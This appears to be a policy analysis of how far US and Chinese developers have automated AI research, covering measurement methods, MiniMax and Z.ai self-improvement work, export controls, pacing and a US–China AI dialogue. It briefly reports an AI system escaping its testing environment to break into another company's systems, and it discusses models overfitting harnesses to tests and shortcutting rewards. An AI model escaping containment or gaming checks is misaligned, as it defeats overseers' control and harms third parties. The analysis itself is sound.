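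The share of projects that AI leads can also understate how much AI speeds up research. An assistant that leads no projects could still double a researcher's speed by helping with every step. METR found that Anthropic's research advances mainly through people working with AI, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. And the share can rise without any speed-up, for instance if Claude runs many extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have thought worth running.

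The amount of code is a weak measure for similar reasons, but it may still be somewhat informative. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code raised research output. Assuming each line is as good as the code people wrote before 2025, Kwa (2026) finds that standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces. The gain would be smaller if Claude writes longer or worse code than people did. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

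Employees' estimates of their productivity gains from AI vary widely, and it is often unclear what they mean. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one interpretation of a fourfold gain. Anthropic would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them and having its technical employees do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as in programming. The post calls it very unlikely that AI is helping Anthropic that much.

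By October, Anthropic employees answering informal Slack polls estimated the gain from the company's newest internal model at about 12-fold. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR's own estimate for the company was about twofold. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median reported gain in speed was threefold, larger than the reported gain in the value of their work.

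The companies' safety policies, as The Rundown AI summarizes them, set thresholds for speed and cost as well as for automation. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. One sign would be sustained improvement across generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is fully automating a team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic's is either replacing all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost or a sharp acceleration caused by automated research, which could happen while the company still employed all of them.

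Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic appears to have done so already. This is her own reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of where it stands.

### Which measures could a government use for a rival?

The House committee wants evidence that is independent and public, and it wants to know about research done without people. None of the available measures fully meets all three requirements:

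| Measure | Independent of the developer? | Public? | Can it detect research done without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | Yes, if an outsider runs them | Yes, in most cases | Only on tasks that people have prepared |
| Time horizons | Yes, when METR runs the tests | Results are public | Only on tasks that people have prepared |
| Shadow evaluations, as in Kirgis and colleagues | Yes | Largely | Yes, for one project at a time |
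| Demonstrations such as A-Evolve-Training | No | Partly | Partly, if the builders report every intervention |
| Companies' internal figures | No | Usually only the headline figures | Yes, if the company records who did what |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Yes, but Anthropic controlled access and redactions | Only partly | Yes, with enough access |

A US agency can run a Chinese open-weight model on any of the public benchmarks, or give it an unpublished research question. This would show what research the model can do, but not whether its developer uses it for research or how often engineers have to intervene when it fails.

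Answering those questions directly requires a company's internal records. METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving because Anthropic gave it access. A Chinese company has little reason to give an American agency the same access. Even if the company published its own figure, the agency would struggle to compare it with Anthropic's 26%, because that number depends on Anthropic's definition of "leads" and on its models' ratings.

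### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

The US government doesn't routinely get this information about American companies either. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026 to change that. They said they were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The announcement from Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, also mentions a recent incident in which an AI system escaped its testing environment and broke into another company's systems.

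The bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. Government tests of models before deployment would have to cover this ability. CAISI could also ask developers in its testing programme for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review and how the developers made those estimates.

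The methods CAISI requests could be as useful as the figures, because CAISI could learn from them whether a company had counted lines of code, hours or projects, and whether people or models had made the ratings. But work done "without human review" can still involve people in other ways. An engineer might choose a project, give the agent detailed instructions and never read the code it wrote. That project would count as unreviewed, although people contributed more to it than to one that an agent completed alone and an engineer approved without looking closely.

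Harrigan's office said on 31 August that the bill would keep participation in NIST's evaluations voluntary and create no new regulatory mandates, MeriTalk reported. The government might therefore lack figures from the company that had automated its research the most, if that company chose not to take part. At the end of August the bill was still at the introductory stage and had to pass both chambers.

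Even if it became law, it would produce no internal data from Chinese companies, but it could help indirectly. If CAISI knew how much research American companies had automated with models of a given ability, it could better estimate how much a Chinese company had automated with a model that scored about the same. The estimate would be rough, because companies with equally good models may have different amounts of compute and trust their agents with different work.

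## How far has China got in automating AI research?

Chinese AI companies already use their models to do some of the work of building new ones, but people still set the goals and make the main decisions. Most of the public detail comes from two companies' accounts of their own work, those of MiniMax and Z.ai, and much of it is hard for outsiders to check. Neither company claims to have automated the whole process. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, said in September that no company had yet dared to claim "fully" self-training models.

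### MiniMax

MiniMax released its M2.7 model on 18 March 2026, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The company describes it as its first model to participate deeply in its own development.

The most detailed example is the company's reinforcement-learning team. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. As MiniMax describes the team's routine, a researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with an agent that runs on M2.7. The agent reviews the literature, prepares the data and launches the experiment. It then reads the logs, looks for odd results, fixes code and adjusts settings. The researcher returns for critical decisions. The company's paper, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), adds that an internal version of M2.7 wrote all the code for the agent's harness.

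MiniMax says M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of this workflow. The company doesn't explain in its announcement how it measured that share, which could be a share of steps or hours, or could be based on the researchers' impressions. If it is a share of researchers' time, and the agent's part took no time, experiments would finish about 1.4 to 2 times as fast. CnTechPost reports that the figure applies only to certain research scenarios, so it is not an estimate for the whole company.

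MiniMax's figure also isn't comparable with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research in February 2026. MiniMax counts work that M2.7 does on a researcher's idea, while Anthropic's figure is for work that Claude leads. MiniMax's much higher figure a month later therefore doesn't show that it was ahead of Anthropic.

In another project, MiniMax asked M2.7 to make a model better at programming by changing the harness around it. M2.7 studied failed attempts, changed the code, ran the tests again and decided whether to keep each change. It did this for over 100 rounds without human help. Its changes included better settings and a way to detect when an agent was stuck in a loop. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests.

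This may literally fit the House committee's phrase "self-improve performance without human intervention", but changing the harness alone isn't recursive self-improvement. M2.7 used test results to decide which changes to keep, so some of the 30% gain may come from fitting the harness to the tests, unless MiniMax measured the final result on separate tasks.

### Z.ai

Z.ai has gone further in describing what it wants to build. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out a plan called "Fully Self Training", in which each GLM model would train in environments that the previous one had built. An environment here is a task with everything a model needs to attempt it, plus an automatic check of the result.

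The company already uses agents to build environments, in roughly this order:

1. Research agents look for patterns in real work and turn jobs that would take senior engineers several days into long tasks that a model can attempt.
2. Other agents attempt each task to confirm that it is solvable.
3. A model writes the automatic check without seeing the correct answer.
4. The system examines attempts at the task for shortcuts that would earn the reward without doing the work.
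5. The check goes into training only if it passes tests of its own, such as not rewarding a model that does nothing.

Z.ai makes training data in a similar way. One model writes problems and solutions, another reviews and tests them, and people check samples by hand. Running the code helps prevent models from approving their own mistakes. 字母榜 mentions a related danger, model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on more rounds of machine-made data.

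These methods could matter a great deal to Z.ai's progress. GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai says a month of extra training on long tasks raised the share of the company's own coding test that the model completed by over 50%. Z.ai doesn't say how many of the environments its models built, and it concedes that the process still needs "a considerable amount of human intervention", with many engineers still involved.

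GLM-5.3 also powered an agent that helped engineers make GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, run faster on Chinese chips. Z.ai says the agent halved the time needed to develop the small routines that run on the chips. The company says in one passage that performance tripled and in another that it improved by 300%, which would normally mean it quadrupled. Both figures are relative to Z.ai's own first version, and the company doesn't estimate what the engineers would have achieved without the agent. The gain made the model cheaper to run but didn't make it better at research.

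Z.ai had a reason to present this work favourably, since it began raising money less than two weeks later. It raised about $5 billion from shares and convertible bonds, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales*, and set aside about 60% of the net proceeds (roughly $3 billion) for its next models and the self-training system. Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* reports that the same 60% also has to pay for computing, including what is used to serve customers. 字母榜 inferred that self-training would receive something like ten billion, presumably in yuan (about $1.5 billion), but the published breakdown gives no separate amount for it.

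### DeepSeek and others

There is much less evidence about DeepSeek. CNA reports that in August 2026 DeepSeek developed a harness that lets models work through tasks with many steps, run code and use other software. AI researchers could use such a harness to automate experiments, but they could also use it for unrelated work, such as building a website. CNA doesn't report whether DeepSeek has used it to train a model, how often people have to step in, or whether anyone outside the company has tested it. For now, the report is evidence only that DeepSeek has a tool it would need to automate its research.

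字母榜 reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are also exploring automated training and that companies already use many of the results, though it gives details only for Z.ai.

### Scores on research and engineering tasks

MiniMax tested M2.7 on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions from the larger MLE-Bench. The model had 24 hours per run and a simple harness that let it criticise its last attempt before trying again. Across three runs, it won a medal in 66.6% of the competitions.

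The table shows this result alongside results from other tests of research or long engineering work. The American models in the first two rows date from about the same period as the Chinese ones, or slightly before.

| Test | Chinese model | American models | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE Bench Lite: competitions in which the model won a medal | MiniMax M2.7: 66.6% | Opus 4.6: 75.7%; GPT-5.4: 71.2%; Gemini 3.1: 66.6% | MiniMax |
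| KernelBench Level 3: speed-up of machine-learning code | GLM-5.1: 3.6 times | Opus 4.6: 4.2 times; Opus 4.5: 2.8 times | Z.ai |
| Gain from rewriting its own harness | GLM-5.3-Flash: 1.93 points | GPT-5.6 Luna: ended below its starting score | Researchers, in a September 2026 paper |
| Open-ended research question | Not tested | Opus 4.8: reviewers rejected both papers | Kirgis and colleagues |
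| Successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human intervention | No comparable figure | OpenAI's agents: over half | OpenAI |

The medal scores are closer than they look. If every model had three runs, Opus 4.6 won about 50 medals in 66 attempts and M2.7 won 44, a difference of two medals per run, much of which could be luck. MiniMax also ran the test in a harness it designed. The competitions are public, so any of the models may have seen solutions during training.

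The KernelBench result, from The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* (Zhipu AI is Z.ai's older name), places GLM-5.1 between Anthropic's models of November 2025 and February 2026. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.1 sped up a database to 21,500 queries a second, compared with a previous best of 3,547 by Opus 4.6. We can learn little from this about how the two models compare, because GLM-5.1 had more than 600 rounds and Opus 4.6 had 50. The run is more interesting as evidence of persistence, because models often stop improving after a few early gains, and by Z.ai's count GLM-5.1 changed its basic approach six times. The Decoder noted at the time that nobody outside the company had evaluated the model.

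*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tests self-improvement more directly, because each model rewrote the harness it used to do the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash gained little, and GPT-5.6 Luna got worse. Both are cheaper models, not their makers' strongest, so the result is a poor guide to which country leads. It does suggest that a gain like the one MiniMax reported is not guaranteed.

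CAISI's tests give an independent, though indirect, comparison. On PortBench, the held-out test of rewriting software, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by a wide margin. Much of AI research is software engineering, so the gap is some reason to doubt that the two countries are as close as the medal scores imply.

### Scarce chips and small teams

An agent that proposes twice as many experiments is of limited use to a company that lacks the chips to run them. Chinese companies have far less compute than leading American ones, so they would reach this limit much sooner. Zilan Qian of GovAI, writing in ChinaTalk, says compute shortages already leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas.

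Scarce compute also gives Chinese labs a strong reason to automate the work that saves it. Z.ai's agent did this kind of work when it helped GLM-5.3-Flash run faster on Chinese chips. Reinforcement learning requires models to attempt tasks a huge number of times, so running them faster could make training cheaper as well. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in a South China Morning Post article, which CNA republished, that Chinese researchers are very good at getting performance from scarce hardware, but that the constraints "do still bite".

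Qian says DeepSeek had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A small company may benefit more from each automated researcher, but it also has fewer people to build the automation and check its output.

Z.ai's plan to have models build environments addresses another weakness, which is that China's industry for producing the specialized data needed in post-training is still at a very early stage. Qian cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that post-training will take up 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. If GLM models could make good training tasks by themselves, Z.ai would depend less on China's data industry.

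Qian also warns that people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. Qian is mostly referring to government documents, but the warning applies to companies too. Z.ai's agents are working systems, while "Fully Self Training" is a plan for a future model. The Chinese road map with five levels of autonomy is even weaker evidence of a working system, and CNA notes that its authors gave no timetable.

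### How large is the American lead?

Grunewald thinks American companies still appear several months ahead. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told The Korea Times that the gap between American and Chinese models is "narrow and fragile". These views are compatible, since a lead of several months could be narrow and fragile, but both are about AI models or companies in general, not automated AI research. China's gains are also fragile because rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index between July and September as American companies released new models.

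A small lag in models could mean a large difference in automated research. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. A company on the same path but six months behind would barely have started automating its research by August. 字母榜 also reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, working from vague instructions, managed the whole post-training of the smaller Luna. None of the Chinese projects described above goes that far.

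However, the methods spread easily. MiniMax ran several of its benchmarks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and had agents working on its training experiments by March. Chinese companies don't need the world's best model to automate debugging, and they may have automated more than they have published.

The evidence suggests that the United States is ahead in automating AI research, because American companies have better models and far more compute, and have publicly claimed more progress. But nobody has measured both countries' automated research in the same way, so any estimate of the lead in months would be a guess.

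### A specimen answer to Congress

A careful official could write the three sentences below. The confidence levels describe the strength of the evidence behind each one.

- "At least two Chinese developers use their own models for part of the work of improving AI, such as debugging experiments and building training tasks, while people set the goals and make the main decisions." **High confidence.** Both companies describe specific uses, and both say that people remain involved, although a claim of full autonomy would have impressed investors more.
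- "We judge that no Chinese developer has an AI system that can repeatedly build better successors without human intervention." **Moderate confidence.** No company claims to have one, but a company or the armed forces could keep such a system secret.
- "American developers are probably ahead in automating AI research, but we cannot reliably estimate by how much." **Low confidence.** The comparison relies mainly on companies' own figures, which measure different things, and on tests of related skills.

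## How do these assessments change policy in Washington and Beijing?

American officials have to decide which chips China may buy, even without a good estimate of how far behind it is in AI. People on all sides can cite estimates of the gap, but the estimates seldom settle the debate, and some of the biggest recent decisions seem to have had other causes.

### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. David Feith (2026) recounts in his Senate Banking Committee testimony, *AI and the American Dream*, that the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them in July, and in December also approved the more powerful H200.

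The administration loosened the rules in both July and December. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3 cut China's lag on the Epoch index to about four months, and by December the lag had grown again. If the size of the gap had driven these decisions, the government would presumably have tightened the rules in July, when the American lead was short.

Pressure from Beijing sometimes mattered more than these assessments. In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to extend its restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a blacklisted Chinese firm. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

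The United States last tightened its export controls after a scandal over chip smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, but later got the job back. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that the government then introduced controls that target smuggling and stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. Washington had known about the rental loophole for years, so a new estimate of China's progress probably didn't prompt the controls.

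Anews also reports that the new restrictions have slowed work on some Chinese models, which is plausible because rented chips may have been the largest part of China's compute. But the report appeared less than three weeks after the Commerce Department acted, too soon for any effect to show up in test scores.

### Four conclusions from the same eight months

People who accept CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind can still disagree about what to do. Each conclusion needs an extra assumption:

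| Conclusion | What it assumes besides the eight months |
|---|---|
| Export controls work | China would be closer without them |
| Export controls have failed | Several years of controls should have produced a longer lag |
| Controls must be tighter | Eight months is too short to be safe, and tighter controls would lengthen it |
| The United States can afford more caution | It can give up part of the eight months without losing the lead |

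Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues for both the first and the third. He bases his case more on chips than on test scores. He cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. He sees Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages and the effort that goes into smuggling as signs of a policy "that is biting".

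Complaints and smuggling show that Chinese companies want more American chips, but not how good their models would be if they had them. Feith also says that vast quantities of restricted technology may have reached China through smuggling and loopholes. If so, Chinese developers have not faced the full effect of the controls, and it is hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused.

His best example is a control that let less through. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have worked together to keep China from getting extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on chips. China still can't make the most advanced chips at scale. This is good evidence that controlling machines can hold back chipmaking, but less direct evidence about whether it can hold back AI models.

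Estimates of China's lag in chips and in AI models can also leave very different impressions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. U.S. government testers put Chinese models months behind. Officials can cite the chip estimate to sound confident or the model estimate to sound worried.

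Feith asked senators to pass six bills, including ones on smuggled chips, rented chips and chipmaking machines. As he describes them, none would make a restriction depend on how far China is behind the United States, so Congress could pass all six without agreeing on how large that gap is or should be.

### Action against distillation

The measured gap also affects the debate on distillation. IFP calculates that the American advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, but tests usually find a lead of six to eight, which leaves roughly five to seven months to be explained.

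If Chinese companies made up the difference by copying American models through distillation (training on their outputs), the natural response is to cut off their access to those models. If they did it through better engineering, chips matter less than Washington assumed, and the case for export controls is weaker. Supporters of controls therefore have a reason to prefer the first explanation, but there is little evidence on how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation.

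Policy on this problem has moved slowly. Feith complained in June that the White House had described it in its April memo but done nothing to counter it. The main public step after that was the September warning from the FBI, the NSA and CISA, which again named the companies. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, one of Feith's six bills, would also have the government share information about the threat with the models' owners.

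### How far could the United States slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By "pacing" he means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances. He argued that American companies' lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warned that if democracies slow down by more than that lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

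A simple calculation shows what his limit would mean. Suppose China needs eight months at its current pace to reach today's best American models. If American companies stopped completely, China would draw level in eight months. If they halved their pace instead, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and last for 16 months. In general,

time until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace),

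where a pace of 1 is each country's normal rate of progress.

A two-month error matters much more here than in the debate on export controls. If officials want to keep at least three months of the lead in reserve, American companies could work at half pace for ten months with an eight-month lead, but for only six months with a six-month lead. CAISI's estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 differ by two months.

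The calculation also assumes that China continues at full speed. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they might slow down too if fewer new ones came out. If they slowed to three-quarters of their normal pace, an American slowdown to half pace would erase the eight-month lead in 32 months instead of 16. But if Chinese companies had automated more of their research, they might speed up and erase the lead sooner.

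Few people in Washington are ready to use such a calculation. Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian replies to Amodei that nobody says how large the lead would have to be before the United States could slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer. Amodei doesn't give a number either in the passages Qian quotes. He recommends keeping the lead "as large as possible".

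Any lead can seem too small if no one has specified how large it must be, so Qian thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against limiting the speed of AI development. When test scores show China behind, people point to its other supposed advantages, but Qian doubts that these would matter much during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and more electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

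Qian's case is stronger for a short slowdown than for a long one. A few months wouldn't give China time to build chip factories, but several years might.

Supporters of a larger lead could fairly reply that they can't name a number of months because they don't know what China will be able to do next, especially if it automates AI research. But they could still say what the lead is for. If it is meant to let hospitals and power companies fix their software before Chinese models can attack it, the lead has to last as long as the repairs take. If the aim is military superiority, nobody may ever be able to say how many months are enough.

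### What Chinese researchers told their premier

In China, too, people have used a gap with the US to argue for a change in policy. In March 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, an institute that develops its own models, briefed Premier Li Qiang. *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that they told him China had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" in generative AI. Chinese companies relied too heavily on Llama, an open-weight model family from the American company Meta. US export restrictions also made it hard for them to train their own models to the same standard.

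The researchers were describing dependence, not a lag in months. A country only a few months behind its rival could still depend on it if its companies build on the rival's models and chips, while a country two years behind could have technology that nobody can take away. For a government that expects more sanctions, dependence may well matter more than the lag.

The institute also stood to gain from its warning, since a government worried about self-sufficiency is likely to pay for more Chinese research. But it had good reason for concern, because American companies owned Llama and the best chips, and Washington had already cut off China's access to those chips.

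Li was receptive, and on a visit to a technology zone in Beijing he promised developers more support and "a more relaxed environment". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, saw a shift from control towards development. He attributed it to both China's weak economy and fear of falling behind the United States.

### Does China loosen its rules when it feels behind?

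Sheehan and his colleague Scott Singer found a longer pattern of this kind. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that China's leaders favour growth when they feel technologically vulnerable and reassert control when they feel strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
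| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong | Crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after the release of ChatGPT | Looser rules, support for companies |
| Since early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1, but with a weak economy | Faster adoption of AI, promises of new AI laws |

In this account, policy depends on how leaders perceive the gap in AI capabilities. A single event can change that perception faster than a series of test scores, as the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1 both did.

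The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only three completed periods. Technological confidence and economic strength also rose and fell together until 2025, so it is hard to tell which of them caused policy to change. Singer and Sheehan point out that the two have now moved in opposite directions for the first time since 2017, which makes the current period both the best test of their idea and the hardest to predict.

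Anews reports that Beijing recently proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking. This may suggest that Beijing considers these tools valuable, since governments are more likely to restrict exports of things they value. But Beijing may simply be worried about who will use the tools, or it may want something to bargain with.

If Singer and Sheehan are right, American assessments could affect Chinese policy directly. An American report that China had almost caught up might encourage Beijing to regulate its companies more heavily, while one that China was falling behind might lead it to relax its safety rules. But Chinese leaders have their own sources and may not accept an American agency's conclusions.

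### How Chinese officials and companies see the gap now

Chinese officials' recent statements are mostly about access to technology. On 4 December, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned the abuse of export controls and the creation of a "technological iron curtain". He was complaining about American policy, and said little about how far behind he thinks China is.

DeepSeek has estimated that its models trail the best ones by three to six months. Feith says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their ambitions. Alibaba and Tencent have recently told investors that Chinese developers will have to rely more on Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

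An investor could take this as a sign of confidence in Chinese chips or as a sign that the companies have no choice. The new models' performance would be better evidence than the announcements.

China's purchases are just as hard to interpret. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s and attributed this to their efforts to develop competing chips. Feith had suggested in June that some officials in Beijing may want to force companies to use Huawei's chips, and that some companies may be waiting for Blackwell, a more advanced generation of Nvidia chips, or already getting better chips by smuggling or renting them. Only some of these explanations imply that Beijing thinks its own chips are good enough.

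Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which he says complicates any talks on cooperation, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A country that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

### The missile gap

American politicians have misjudged a rival's technology before. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and then launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the following year, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States then expected to have. Politicians and journalists called the difference the "missile gap".

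The estimates largely described what Soviet factories could build if the government made missiles a priority, but many people took them as forecasts of what the factories would build. President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs taken by U-2 spy planes. But the planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he couldn't use the photographs in public debate because they were secret.

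In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a spy satellite. Satellites soon photographed much more of the Soviet Union than spy planes had, and a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, supplied documents on the missile programme. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missile launchers. The true number was probably lower still, and the missile gap was in the United States' favour.

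Several groups had gained from the mistake. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest estimates, and the Air Force stood to get money for bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave lower ones. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also benefited for a while, because he had boasted about missiles he didn't have. Kennedy's government kept expanding the American missile force even after learning that the gap didn't exist.

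### Does the comparison hold?

The comparison holds best for forecasts. Analysts in the 1950s confused what a rival could build with what it was building, and anyone who treats Z.ai's plan for "Fully Self Training" as a working system would make the same mistake. Secrecy could cause similar trouble. If the most accurate assessment of China's automated research ends up in a classified annex, officials who know a public claim is wrong may not be able to explain why.

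The comparison with the missile gap fails in some ways. In 1960 many Americans believed their country was falling behind, whereas nearly all of today's estimates put it ahead. Washington could not examine Soviet missiles, but anyone with enough hardware can test DeepSeek's published weights, so an error as large as the missile gap is unlikely for released models.

Analysts today may find it harder to assess a rival's unreleased AI systems than earlier analysts found it to assess a rival's missiles. Satellites could eventually settle arguments about missiles because a missile on its launch pad is recognisable in a photograph, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the models inside it can do.

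Assessors exaggerated Soviet strength in the missile gap, but they have also underestimated it. In mid-1949 the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one that August. An assessor who is afraid of exaggerating a rival's capabilities may underestimate them instead.

### Who gains from today's estimates?

Anthropic has an interest in several parts of the debate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the American lead to be as large as possible, and the company's accusations are among the main public evidence of distillation. Chinese companies sell cheaper alternatives to its models, so controls that slowed those companies would help Anthropic's business. This doesn't mean that Amodei is insincere, and pacing AI development could cost Anthropic money by delaying its own models.

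Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it would earn more if it could sell better chips to China. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind" America in AI. Someone who wants tighter controls could make the same claim to show that they are urgent, while a chip seller could use it to argue that controls haven't worked and have mainly cost American companies sales.

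Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Huang told Congress on 3 December, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". Nvidia would have been better off if he could have said smuggling was rare, although by then a denial might not have been credible. DeepSeek's admission that it trails American companies is useful for the same reason.

CAISI has a reason to exaggerate the threat from China, because it could more easily ask Congress for a larger budget if China were catching up than if China were two years behind. But it hasn't won much money. A more serious concern may be that CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also grants export licences for chips and promotes American technology abroad. The department could use a finding that China is far behind to defend its past decisions on exports.

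Agencies also blame each other. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent pointed to the Commerce Department's failure to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Although the new chip rule was formally Commerce's, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Each agency may prefer the estimate that makes its rival's policy look worse. During the missile gap debate, the disagreement between the Air Force and the other services was a useful warning that the numbers were uncertain. Policymakers today would benefit from seeing such disagreements rather than a single agreed figure.

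### The US–China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI directly. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new AI safety talks. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. The first session of the dialogue was part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

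Both governments announced the dialogue after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month. They said they would discuss risks and benefits, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and meet again in or by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, but didn't adopt it.

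In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This is the plan closest to shared measurement, though it falls well short of testing models together or exchanging results.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

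Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. The Chinese account says AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

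Washington and Beijing scheduled the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether the session took place or what it produced.

### What shared measurement could do

Shared measurement would at first be most useful for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. He suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country.

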